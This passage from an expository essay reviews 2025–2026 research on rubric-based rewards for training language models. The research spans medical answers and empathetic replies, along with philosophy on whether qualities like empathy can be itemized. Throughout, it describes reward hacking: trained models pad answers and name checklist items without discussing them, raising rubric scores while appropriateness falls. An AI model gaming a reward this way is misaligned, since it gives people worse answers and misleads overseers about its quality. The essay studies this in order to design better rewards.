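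The bereavement rubric has the same gap. It forbids judging the user or playing down her loss, but a reply could add ten tips for coping with grief without losing any points.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria over the course of training, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the *proportion* of claims that were false barely correlated with meeting those criteria, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the weighted sum as a rival explanation for such declines.

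The trained model also lost quality on HealthBench questions, but by only 0.24 points. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and 22.5% of their weight goes to correctness and things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues find the smaller effects consistent with that better balance. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated quality didn't use them, so the balance can't explain why this loss was smaller. The questions may have been different enough to account for it.

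### How free of a rubric the judges were

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to score five named dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall mark. They were also told to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. That is sensible medical advice, but it makes the judges more likely to decide against long answers.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such instructions matter. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, one of the paper's trained models beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical questions. Under a different set of instructions, it won on 88.6%. The paper doesn't report a win rate under the second set for a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so we can't tell whether that model would also have gone from losing to winning. But 78.4% is clearly not a direct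 measurement of quality.

The judges who noticed the decline were working from a list of five dimensions, which is also a problem for using the result as evidence that quality can't be itemized. The list's terms were broad and partly evaluative (the top mark for conciseness requires that "every sentence earns its place"), and the judges could weigh the dimensions as they liked. Even so, their judgments were very different from an expert's sense of something that nobody can put into words.

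### Attempts to supply the missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues left it to others to add the penalties and test their effect. Ryu and colleagues added them, using the same base model and medical training questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-5.4, without the rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | Win rate | Share of rubric met | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
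| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general penalties added to the list | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on the existing penalties | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Precision, by criteria rewritten at every step | 14.3% | 36.8% | 6,699 |
| Precision, by criteria written for each prompt before training | 20.7% | 38.0% | 6,748 |
| Precision, by two general tests of every sentence | 44.0% | 33.8% | 4,312 |
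| Precision, by the full method | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |
| One overall preference, without item scores | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |

The untrained model met 22.6% of the rubric, with answers of 2,432 characters on average.

Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Ryu and colleagues treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, meaning how much of the required content the answer covers, and combine the two:

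$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This reward is low if either part is low, so a model can't make up for padding by covering more of the list.

The two general penalties required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. They barely helped as extra items on the list, but helped much more when applied to each sentence. One likely reason is that if all 16 long answers in a GRPO group contain at least one unnecessary sentence, they all fail the item, so it has no effect on training. Testing each sentence can still distinguish an answer with three unnecessary sentences from one with twelve.

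In the full method, a language model matches each sentence to the criteria it helps meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share, so repeating a point earns little. This method had a win rate of 68%, compared with 44% for asking the model directly which sentences were necessary. That is some evidence against the view that quality is hard to itemize, because the more mechanical procedure did better than the open question.

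But in the bereaved daughter's case, the method would probably favor the stock reply even more than the ordinary rubric does. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, and her rubric has no criterion about the eulogy. On a plausible marking, four of the stock reply's five sentences help to meet a criterion, while only two of the shorter reply's five do (the condolence and the closing question). If every sentence counts as factually correct, the stock reply scores 0.89 and the shorter reply 0.50. The gap grows from 0.33 under the ordinary rubric to 0.39 because the new reward treats the advice about the eulogy as padding. Removing material that meets no criterion improves a reply only if the rubric has the right criteria.

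The damage also varies considerably. The ordinary rubric produced answers of 9,195 characters here and 5,778 in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run. The training judges and some settings differed, and neither team reports repeated runs, so small differences in the table don't mean much. But the jump from 3% to 68% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

### Whether the ways to go wrong can be listed

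Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are lopsided because it's much easier to list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain than all the ways it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Their explanation came out of trying to train a medical chatbot, but it sounds like a claim familiar to people who think thick concepts resist decomposition, that nobody can codify how such a concept applies to new cases.

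However, the same argument would imply that multiplication can't be codified. Nobody could list every wrong answer to 7 × 8, but "anything other than 56" covers them all. A complete statement of what is right makes a list of errors unnecessary. So the difficulty of listing errors supports uncodifiability only if nobody can state what is right either, and whether anyone can do that for empathy was the original question.

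In medicine, there is a fairly strong case that the gap is a repairable defect. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers errors its author never thought of. Physicians gave penalties a much larger share of the weight in HealthBench, so 8.6% isn't a natural limit. Developers can also add a fixed set of penalties for known failures, although *Rubric Dropout* points out that somebody has to write them. Ryu and colleagues recovered a great deal of quality without listing every possible mistake.

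The other side can reply that a general penalty works only because the judge already knows how to apply it. A judge needs medical knowledge to apply "contains no incorrect statements", and it needs to recognize tactlessness to apply "contains nothing tactless", so the second penalty still contains most of the original concept, only negated. McDowell's followers would say that tactless remarks have no more in common, in non-evaluative terms, than tactful ones do. They could add that in Ryu and colleagues' experiment the penalties written for particular prompts did worse than the general tests. That result isn't decisive, because a language model wrote those penalties and may have written them badly.

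Both replies seem right about different things. Ryu and colleagues' result is good evidence that developers can repair this fault in rubrics for medical answers, where truth and relevance matter most, but it isn't evidence that they could do the same for tact using only criteria like word limits. Testing that would require repeating the comparison on replies to people in distress, with one set of penalties limited to plain features (no lists, no more than 80 words, no repeated condolences) and another that uses words such as "dismissive". If the plain penalties closed as much of the gap, the evaluative words would not be essential.

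### Omissions are harder for judges to notice

Rubric authors find it easier to list what should be present than what shouldn't, but LLM judges are worse at detecting missing content than content that shouldn't be there. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of clinical notes by adding, altering or removing a fact. They tested whether eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the original, which guessing would achieve half the time. The judges succeeded between 79% and 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

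Rewording the question didn't help much, but listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one did help. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. That's far from good, but the eight original designs couldn't reliably flag incomplete notes more often than complete ones. So checking against a list can catch omissions that an overall judgement misses.

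List writers similarly tend to overlook what is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed answer keys for 240 vocabulary items. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers had planted, but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. A larger model recovered 38% of the deletions, mostly by proposing a great many additions, many of them wrong. These are older models, but the results suggest that when a model finds no gaps in a rubric, that is weak evidence that the rubric is complete.

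The stock reply's main fault is that it never mentions the eulogy or the estrangement. Penalties for padding would barely lower its score, because it's under 70 words, and a judge without a rubric might not notice the omission.

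## What changes when the same criteria are combined differently

To score empathy with a rubric, a developer splits it into criteria, then combines the scores on those criteria with an aggregation rule. Even with good criteria and an accurate judge, a bad rule can rank replies in the wrong order.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one answer names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If all the criteria have equal weight, the wrong answer scores higher.

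### How a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed one

*The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Moore warned against assuming that it is, and counterexamples are easy to find, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. Scoring replies with a weighted sum means treating their value as additive, so a reply that misses the most important thing can earn the points back elsewhere.

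The bereavement rubric has this problem even with an item about the eulogy, since the stock reply still wins by 0.80 to 0.73. Suppose the developer keeps all six criteria and their weights, but sorts them into two groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

| Group | Weight | Stock reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the loss, helps with the eulogy, invites the user to say more | 2.7 | fails | holds |
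| Names a feeling, does not judge, mentions counselling | 2.2 | holds | fails |
| Reward | 4.9 in all | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The shorter reply now wins only because of how the criteria are grouped. If the eulogy criterion swapped places with the one about naming a feeling, the stock reply would win by 0.55 to 0. If all six criteria formed one group, both replies would score 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the effect of grouping through incentives. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's reply meets criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ raises the expected reward at a fixed rate, which is the criterion's share of the total weight. If the criterion belongs to a group $I_k$ with total weight $W_k$, and the model meets the criteria independently of one another, the rate is

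$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in I_k,\; j\neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the model acknowledges the loss 95% of the time, invites the user to say more 90% of the time and helps with the eulogy 10% of the time. Under the sum, the rates are 0.20 for the eulogy and 0.14 for the invitation. In the first group of the table, they are 0.47 and 0.05, so improving at the eulogy raises the score about nine times as much as the same improvement at the invitation. But the product becomes tiny when a model rarely meets any of the criteria. If it met each of these three 10% of the time, every rate would be below 0.01, and training would have little signal.

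Sums have other weaknesses. Yazdani and colleagues point out that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* argues that equal weights may not have equal effects when a judge gives graded scores. If a judge typically gives 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the second, even if the judge is right about both.

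### The same medical criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several rules for combining criteria by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, three times with each reward. A judge not used in training then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well an answer meets HealthBench's rubrics for the particular case. Appropriateness is how well it meets separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

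| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups that must hold jointly, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One mark for the whole list, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
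| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of that loss. The whole-list mark, which Gunjal and colleagues introduced as an alternative to the sum, recovered nearly 40%. Coverage was slightly higher under both rules than under the sum, so the models didn't become more appropriate by learning less of the rubric.

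In ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, a language model sorts a list of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group. In one case, where a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups covering recognition of an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The first group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

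Strict conjunction doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness. Another version merged all the criteria into a single group and scored 36.9, though its coverage was a little lower. In the single-group version, about two thirds of the sets of responses to the same prompt received identical rewards, which provide no training signal. In all the successful rules, no criterion earns credit entirely on its own.

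Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The paper tripled the weight of the critical criteria (13.5% of the total) and gave no weight to criteria that were duplicates or concerned formatting. *Rubric Dropout* tested shifting weight towards the criteria whose verdicts vary most between responses. This did worse than ordinary training on questions unlike those in training, possibly because the criteria with varying verdicts are the ones the model is learning to game.

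### Edits to answers before any training

The paper also measured what each rule rewards before training anything. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, same wording | Whole list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
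| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Leave out the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the criteria are summed, an answer gains more by mentioning a medical term than it loses by omitting the most important decision. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for mentioning terms, which probably explains much of its benefit.

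Combining the criteria this way doesn't make the key recommendation count for more, though. Leaving it out still lowers the score by less than a point, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raises it. The incentive formula may explain why: if the untrained model's answer already fails most of the groups, missing one more criterion doesn't change the result for those groups.

According to the paper, no criterion forbids the needless test, and an answer loses no points for it when the scores for each criterion are added up. When the same judge uses the whole list to give the answer a single mark, it takes off 4.5 points for the test. That mark seems to depend on the judge's own standard of good medical advice as well as the list.

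### The loss that remains

All the medical models trained on these rubric rewards stayed below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric stops criteria within a group from compensating for one another, but it still adds the groups together, so a model can keep earning reward by writing more. The model trained with ProRubric wrote answers over three times as long as the untrained model's.

The optimization reading explains some of the remaining loss. In a second set of training runs, appropriateness fell under the weighted sum from about 56 to 36 within 50 steps, and to 24 by step 300. Under ProRubric, the better rule, it fell more slowly, to 50 at step 50 and 35 by the end.

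Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked much better with ProRubric than with the weighted sum. Under a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and the weighted sum scored 27.9. That leaves only 6 points of the original 28-point loss, which limits how much of the loss undecomposability can explain. But ProRubric's gain in coverage also shrank, from 8 points to about 4. Someone who favours the undecomposability reading can object that the model learned less and so had less opportunity to exploit what the list leaves out.

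A missing criterion also caused some of the loss. The paper added one broad criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it reached 43.1. The improvement isn't surprising, because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Applying it also takes a fair amount of evaluative judgment, so its success doesn't suggest that thin checks would be enough.

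Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, did better than all of these, ending at 66.3, well above the untrained model. The examples came from the dataset that supplied the medical rubrics, and each was the best of six answers by rubric score. So rubric scores didn't prevent a good result when they were used only to select examples. Choosing the best of six is much weaker optimization than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, so the result also fits the optimization reading. But the examples may have come from a more capable model, in which case imitating them would help even if the rubrics were poor. Supervised training also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult science test by 12 points, whereas training with either the weighted sum or ProRubric raised it by about 7.

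### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

To compare subjects, the paper used another measure of appropriateness with four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The last column gives the reward under the weighted sum for naming a checklist item without discussing it.

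| Subject | Untrained score | Change under weighted sum | Change under ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where naming things raises the score most. Science answers also got worse, even though science criteria often require something like a particular derivation, which an answer can't satisfy just by mentioning it. The paper attributes the decline in science to the sum's reward for correct but unrequested material, which added 10.8 points in the editing test. But the same kind of material added 18.9 points in writing, where appropriateness rose, so this reward can't fully account for the differences between subjects. The paper has no firm explanation for the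 writing result.

The wording of the criteria also mattered more in science than in dialogue. In dialogue, new rules for combining the original criteria brought appropriateness back close to the untrained level. In science, new rules recovered at most about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

The rubrics also differed. Science questions had 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, while questions in the other subjects had 27 to 32 criteria with positive weights. Four subjects are too few to tell whether the subject or the rubric's structure made the difference. In dialogue, two judges who compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the trained model's, so this measure doesn't settle which answers are better.

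### Prerequisites and stricter rules

Sometimes a criterion should count only if the response meets another one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the response gets its facts wrong. False credit propagation occurs when a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition it depends on is absent. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistake, since the response may really have used evidence.

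In their method, a language model reads the question and the rubric before training and marks which criteria depend on which. A formula then reduces a criterion's score if its prerequisites fail:

$$a_i = s_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \bigl[\,1 - (1-k_{ij})(1-a_j)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $a_i$ is the adjusted score and $D_i$ is the set of criteria it depends on. The number $k_{ij}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply at all without $j$. Suppose "suggests what she could say in the eulogy" depends strongly on "recognizes that she was estranged from her father". A reply that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second would get 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.25, for its suggestion.

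Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical, writing and legal rubrics. It averaged 66.4 with the weighted sum and 72.6 with this method. Dependencies chosen at random did slightly worse than none, so the improvement didn't come just from giving less credit. A stricter version, which cancelled all credit when a prerequisite failed, scored only 64.0. One likely reason is that a single mistake by the judge could then remove credit the response deserved. Writing the conditions into the criteria and summing as usual scored 69.9, so better drafting alone produced a little over half of the improvement.

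These scores are weaker evidence than the physicians' held-out criteria, because they come from the same kind of rubric that the models trained on. Lv and colleagues also compared the trained models only with one another, so their results don't show whether the weighted sum had made answers worse. In a blind test, people preferred the new method's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric.

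Other experiments support rules of different strictness. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, a model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1, while one rewarded in proportion to the criteria it met scored 53.6. The strict rule has an advantage here because tests of instruction following usually also require a response to meet every instruction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is strict only about essential criteria. A response that fails one of these gets nothing, and if it passes them all, additional criteria can refine its score.

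A sum can also behave like a conjunction if a developer transforms the scores first. For example, adding the logarithms of the scores ranks responses exactly as multiplying the scores would, so a score near zero on one item is very hard to make up elsewhere. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applied a transformation with a similar effect to two rewards before adding them, and this improved the trained models more than adding the untransformed rewards did.

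Separate verdicts can also work better than an overall mark. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that on reasoning questions, a model learned more from separate verdicts on each criterion than from a single overall rating, which tended to be noisy.

### Whether a joint score still decomposes the quality

In the medical results, identically worded items did considerably less damage when they were combined by a different rule. This is evidence against blaming the items alone, and it is what the faulty-rubric reading predicts if the aggregation is at fault.

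A defender of thick concepts can reply that holism about reasons also predicts this. If naming a possible diagnosis is valuable only as part of a sensible assessment, a rule that gives it a fixed value will go wrong. But holism is an objection only to rules that add up fixed values, and "give credit only if both A and B hold" is an explicit rule that doesn't do that. To show that thick concepts resist decomposition, the defender still needs the particularist's stronger claim that nobody can state how the criteria combine.

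The philosopher W. D. Ross took a position like this about duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he accepted general principles about separate duties, but didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall. Someone could similarly hold that we can list what tends to make a reply empathetic, but need judgement to decide how empathetic a particular reply is overall.

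The whole-list mark fits that view quite well. The developer supplies the items and the judge decides how to combine them, so a reader can't tell from the list how the judge will mark a reply. The points lost for the needless test suggest that the judge also considers things that aren't on the list. The whole-list mark is at most a partial decomposition, and its success is compatible with the claim that no explicit rule could replace the judge.

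The groups of criteria that must hold jointly are harder to classify. In principle, a program could combine separate verdicts on each criterion. But in the medical experiment, the judge gave one verdict on each group, so it may have contributed some evaluation of its own. ProRubric depends even more on the judge, because its instructions call for criteria that a judge can apply only by understanding the whole answer. Lv and colleagues' method is the clearest case of decomposition, since the judge scores every criterion and a formula combines the scores.

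A language model still had to decide which criteria belong together, and that can require understanding the case. In the bereavement example, the grouping works only if someone sees that acknowledging the loss does little good without helping with the eulogy. But once someone has written the grouping down, others can examine and dispute it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that any assignment of value can count as additive if the units are large enough, since in the extreme case the only unit is the complete situation. Similarly, a rubric whose only item is "is an empathetic reply" would be additive, but it wouldn't decompose anything. A developer can still learn a good deal about what makes an answer good from four groups made from 32 criteria, but much less from a single mark for the whole list.

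These rules also represent one kind of holism poorly, in which the same feature improves some replies and makes others worse. In a joint group, meeting a criterion may add nothing, but it can't make the reply worse. Yazdani and colleagues' method likewise treats meeting a criterion as a sign of quality in every case. But mentioning counselling makes a reply worse for some mourners. Lv and colleagues' method could handle this by listing the feature twice, once as a credit and once as a penalty, with a different condition for each. Whoever writes the criteria would have to know those conditions in advance, and particularists doubt that this is possible in general.

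A fairly simple experiment would show how much the judge contributes. Using the same groups of criteria, researchers could train one copy of a model on the judge's single verdict for each group and another on separate verdicts for each criterion, which a program combines with "and". If both copies gave equally appropriate answers, the explicit rule would account for their quality. If the first copy did much better, and the judge was equally accurate on the separate criteria, part of the quality would come from the judge's reading of the whole answer. The experiment would be especially useful with replies to people in distress, because none of the models compared here was trained specifically to comfort people.

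## Whether finer, case-specific rubrics reduce formulaic answers

The stock reply will satisfy any rubric general enough to fit every mourner. A developer who had read the bereaved daughter's message could instead require the reply to recognize that she and her father weren't speaking, suggest something she can honestly say on Friday, and acknowledge that other people's praise of him makes the speech harder. The shorter reply meets all three of these criteria, and the stock reply meets none. If formulaic answers come from badly written rubrics, criteria this specific should reduce them.

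Several teams have had language models write case-specific criteria. Most tested the results on medical or general questions, and one tested them on emotional support.

### Criteria written for a single prompt

Gunjal and colleagues think their generic list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required and the usual ways of getting it wrong. They also varied who wrote the rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

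| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. When it hadn't seen one, its rubrics were barely better than comparing each response with the reference answer. But these results are rubric scores, and a formulaic answer can also meet a rubric's criteria, so they don't show whether the answers became less formulaic.

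### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Two good answers often meet every criterion in a rubric, so they tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that these ties matter more than mistakes about bad answers. Under the usual training objective, the ideal trained model writes response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model's responses are spread evenly over rewards from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, about 63% of responses come from what used to be the top tenth, and less than 1% from the bottom half. A rubric that misranks the best responses therefore affects most of what the model goes on to write.

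The method collects answers from models stronger than the one in training to rank the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and turns what distinguishes them into a new or sharper criterion. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the response to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

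For each rubric, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that rubric over Qwen3-8B, and how often judgments based on the rubric matched GPT-4.1's on pairs of strong answers.

| Rubric | Win rate: general | Win rate: health | Win rate: finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
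| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| The same, from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the win rates, so part of the gain may come from fitting GPT-4.1's preferences. But the health model's score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Agreement below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a tie counted as an error.

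In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with only one pair of answers, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Models trained on rubrics refined over several rounds with varied answers held their gains for much longer but eventually declined too. The faulty-rubric reading explains why better rubrics delayed the decline, and the optimization reading explains why the decline still happened.

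These refinements had little to do with thick qualities. A language model sorted the changes to the health rubrics, and only 0.5% concerned tone or communication quality. The largest group, at 16.7%, required responses to state or justify something explicitly. GPT-4.1's instructions encouraged such changes, since they called for objective criteria and gave "the response must be accurate" as an example of a criterion that is too vague.

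### Repairs before and during training

It's hard to predict how a model will fail. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% whether or not its rubrics included pitfalls to avoid, and they suspect that the model writing the pitfalls couldn't anticipate the important ones. Instead of predicting failures, Yang and colleagues have a model write a bad answer that still gets full marks, then repair the rubric to catch it.

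The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.7%. When it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric without trying to make it bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

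Yang and colleagues also tested the trained models on the hard part of HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Neither the rubrics nor the training used its physician-written criteria. Of the five qualities HealthBench measures, communication is probably the closest to a thick concept. Training on the repaired rubrics raised communication scores by 2.5 to 3.6 points in all three models, while training on the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics lowered them by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

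Other methods change the rubric during training. Yang and colleagues describe Online Rubrics Elicitation (2025) as finding new criteria by comparing the model's current responses with reference responses. At the end of each training stage, Fan and Yoon give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, and they have a language model use recent responses to clarify ambiguous wording. They accept a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges and leaves the original requirement unchanged.

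On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with an answer key, this method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training. On the accuracy part of the hard HealthBench questions, with GPT-5.5 as judge, it gained about 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also includes stricter checks for evidence and an extra reward. But in one of the models, freezing the rubrics' wording and weights lowered the HealthBench score by 3.2 points, more than that model had gained over ordinary training. Each result comes from a single training run.

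Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh copy of that model on the finished rubric from the start. The copy scored 9.0 on HealthBench, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 13.0 for the full method. Ordinary training with a static judge had reached 10.6. If this result holds in repeated runs, much of the benefit came from changing the rubric's emphasis as the model's mistakes changed. So the success of an evolving rubric is weak evidence that its final version captures the quality.

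### A new empathy rubric at every turn

A person's needs can change from one message to the next in a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), a method for following these changes. Before each reply, a rubric generator reads the conversation so far and writes criteria under three headings. Cognitive empathy is understanding the user's situation and helping to clarify it. Affective empathy is recognizing and accepting what the user feels, without exaggerated or formulaic displays. Proactive empathy is strengthening the user's ability to move forward, which takes more than advice or general encouragement.

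The generator also gives each heading a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A judge scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_{d} w_d \,\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C_d|} s_{d,i}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$, $C_d$ is its set of criteria and $s_{d,i}$ is the score on criterion $i$. All the candidate replies at a given turn face the same rubric.

One user in the paper is frustrated about a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The generator gave proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. The reply's average scores on these were 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5, for a weighted total of 3.25. Swapping the affective and proactive weights would have lowered the total to 3.05. This difference is small, but GRPO compares replies only with one another, so it could still change which reply training favours.

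Huang and colleagues first trained the generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate 1,500 rubrics that a larger model had written from the conversation, the supporter's actual reply and labels for the tactics in that reply. They then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies for which human annotators had chosen the better one. Its reward was higher when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher, and when the rubric's heaviest weight matched the kind of support that reply mostly gave. The team then froze the generator and used it to train other models.

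They added CARE to two existing methods for training supportive models, RLVER and MICA, by replacing only the reward:

| Benchmark and judge | RLVER | RLVER with CARE | MICA | MICA with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 94.8 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.1 | 95.8 | 52.1 | 94.8 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 25.4 | 36.7 |
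| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.2 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| EQBench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.0 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

SentientBench and EMPA score conversations with simulated users, while EQBench3 uses role-play and has models analyse transcripts. CARE scored higher in every comparison, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, RLVER gained 70 points when judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19 when judged by GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model supplied the training scores, so the two DeepSeek models may favour the same kinds of answers. That can't fully explain the larger gain, because RLVER also gained 69 points when judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

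EQBench3 also scores several qualities separately. CARE made replies more humanlike and less warm under all three judges and with both training methods. With GPT-5.5 as judge, warmth fell from 10.2 to 7.8 in the RLVER model. We can't tell from the scores whether the model stopped gushing or became a little cold.

The comparison with RLVER doesn't isolate the effect of a changing rubric, because RLVER's own reward comes from a simulated user's emotions. Huang and colleagues' ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, are more useful. These are results on SentientBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge:

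| Reward | Score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| MICA's reward model, one score per reply | 22.9 | 1.3% |
| New rubric each turn, from a generator trained only on the examples | 28.2 | 10.7% |
| Six fixed criteria, with weights that change each turn | 41.6 | 1.3% |
| Criteria that change each turn, with equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% |
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% |

Holding the criteria fixed lowered performance by 50 points and holding the weights fixed lowered it by 27, so the criteria mattered more, as the faulty-rubric reading predicts. However, the generator that had only imitated examples also wrote a new rubric for every turn, and its average score was worse than that of six fixed criteria with well-chosen weights. Writing a rubric for each case therefore isn't enough if the generator does it badly. A test with both the criteria and the weights fixed would also have been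 useful, since most developers would otherwise use that kind of rubric.

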